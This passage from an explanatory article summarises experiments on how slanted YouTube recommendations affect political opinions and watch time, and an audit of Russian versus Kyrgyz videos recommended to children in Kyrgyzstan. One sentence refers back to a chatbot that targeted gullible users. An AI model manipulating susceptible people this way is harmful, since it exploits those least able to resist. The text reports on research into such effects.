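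The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two recommenders. After each video, the slanted recommender offered three videos from the same side and one from the other, while the balanced one offered two of each. People with clear views started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Everyone answered questions about the issue a week before and immediately afterwards, and the researchers averaged the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

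The slanted recommender changed what people watched. It raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share for conservatives by 12. But it had only two statistically significant effects on policy opinions, both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. An effect of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving up one level on every five-level question. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so a large immediate effect on the average person is unlikely.

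However, the two recommenders led to very similar viewing. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 points is a quarter to half of one video. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, so they saw only one or two minutes of different content. Opinions moved more clearly when the contrast was greater. Among moderates with the slanted recommender, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With the balanced recommender, the starting video made no detectable difference.

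The fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become increasingly extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the two versions had the same effect on opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues also found that real recommendations on the issues they studied tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

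They caution that people might react differently after months of exposure, or to topics other than gun control and the minimum wage. The recommendations also weren't based on anyone's viewing history. As with the chatbot that targeted gullible users, the averages could hide a small susceptible group. Moving 2% of people by 0.2 would change the average by only 0.004, far too little for these experiments to detect. In an experiment on X that lasted about seven weeks, switching on the ranked feed did change some political attitudes.

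The slanted recommender also affected how long some people stayed on the site. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video stayed 4.9 minutes less with slanted recommendations. Training a recommender on watch time could therefore lead it to slant recommendations for some users and balance them for others, whatever the effect on their opinions.

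### Kyrgyz children and Russian videos

Recommendations can also affect which language people hear. Russian is an official language in Kyrgyzstan, and Kyrgyz parents told researchers they were worried that YouTube was making their children prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with automated browsers that varied in location, search terms and viewing history. All of the browsers gave Kyrgyz as their preferred language, so the audit can't show whether YouTube responds to that setting.

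New users in Bishkek, the capital, got about as many Russian videos as Kyrgyz ones on their homepages. The mix wasn't significantly different in Kochkor, a village where almost nobody is a native Russian speaker. YouTube may have been unable to tell from the internet connection whether a browser was in Bishkek or Kochkor, so this doesn't prove that it ignores the local language. The site has also changed since then. When Chouaki and colleagues ran a later audit, new users got no homepage recommendations until they had watched a video.

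Search terms popular with children returned more Russian videos and fewer Kyrgyz ones than adults' search terms did, even after the researchers translated every term into both languages. Part of the reason may be that some words, such as "Minecraft", look the same in Russian and Kyrgyz. For these words, the odds of getting a Russian video were almost five times the odds of getting a Kyrgyz one.

In the test of viewing history, browsers played ten videos for children or adults, in Kyrgyz or Russian, and then browsed for eight steps. Recommendations stayed mostly Russian after Russian children's videos and mostly Kyrgyz after Kyrgyz videos for adults. After Kyrgyz children's videos, Kyrgyz was the most common language at first, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones.

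The recommendations moved away from what the user had watched, which is almost the opposite of a filter bubble. The bots that copied far-right viewers also drifted towards more mainstream videos when they followed recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe that drift as moderating, but a family trying to keep a minority language alive would not welcome a similar drift.

Escher and colleagues argue that a shortage of Kyrgyz videos can't explain their results. Two channels alone have over 1,300 hours of children's videos in Kyrgyz, enough for an hour a day for almost four years. They add that if supply determined recommendations, most would be in English, the most common language on YouTube. But a recommender trained on engagement doesn't pick videos in proportion to supply. It may favour Russian videos because children in Kyrgyzstan already watch them. In the researchers' earlier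 fieldwork, 70 of the 74 videos they saw children watching were in Russian. Recommendations may have helped create that habit, but the audit had no equivalent of the control bot, so it can't show what the children would have watched without them.

The study found that families can get more Kyrgyz recommendations for a child by having the child share a device with a Kyrgyz-speaking adult. Some browsers played ten Kyrgyz videos for adults before the children's videos, to simulate a parent using the device first. When the children's videos were also in Kyrgyz, Kyrgyz recommendations outnumbered both Russian and English ones at all eight steps. Even when the children's videos were in Russian, there were more Kyrgyz recommendations than the child would have got on a separate device.
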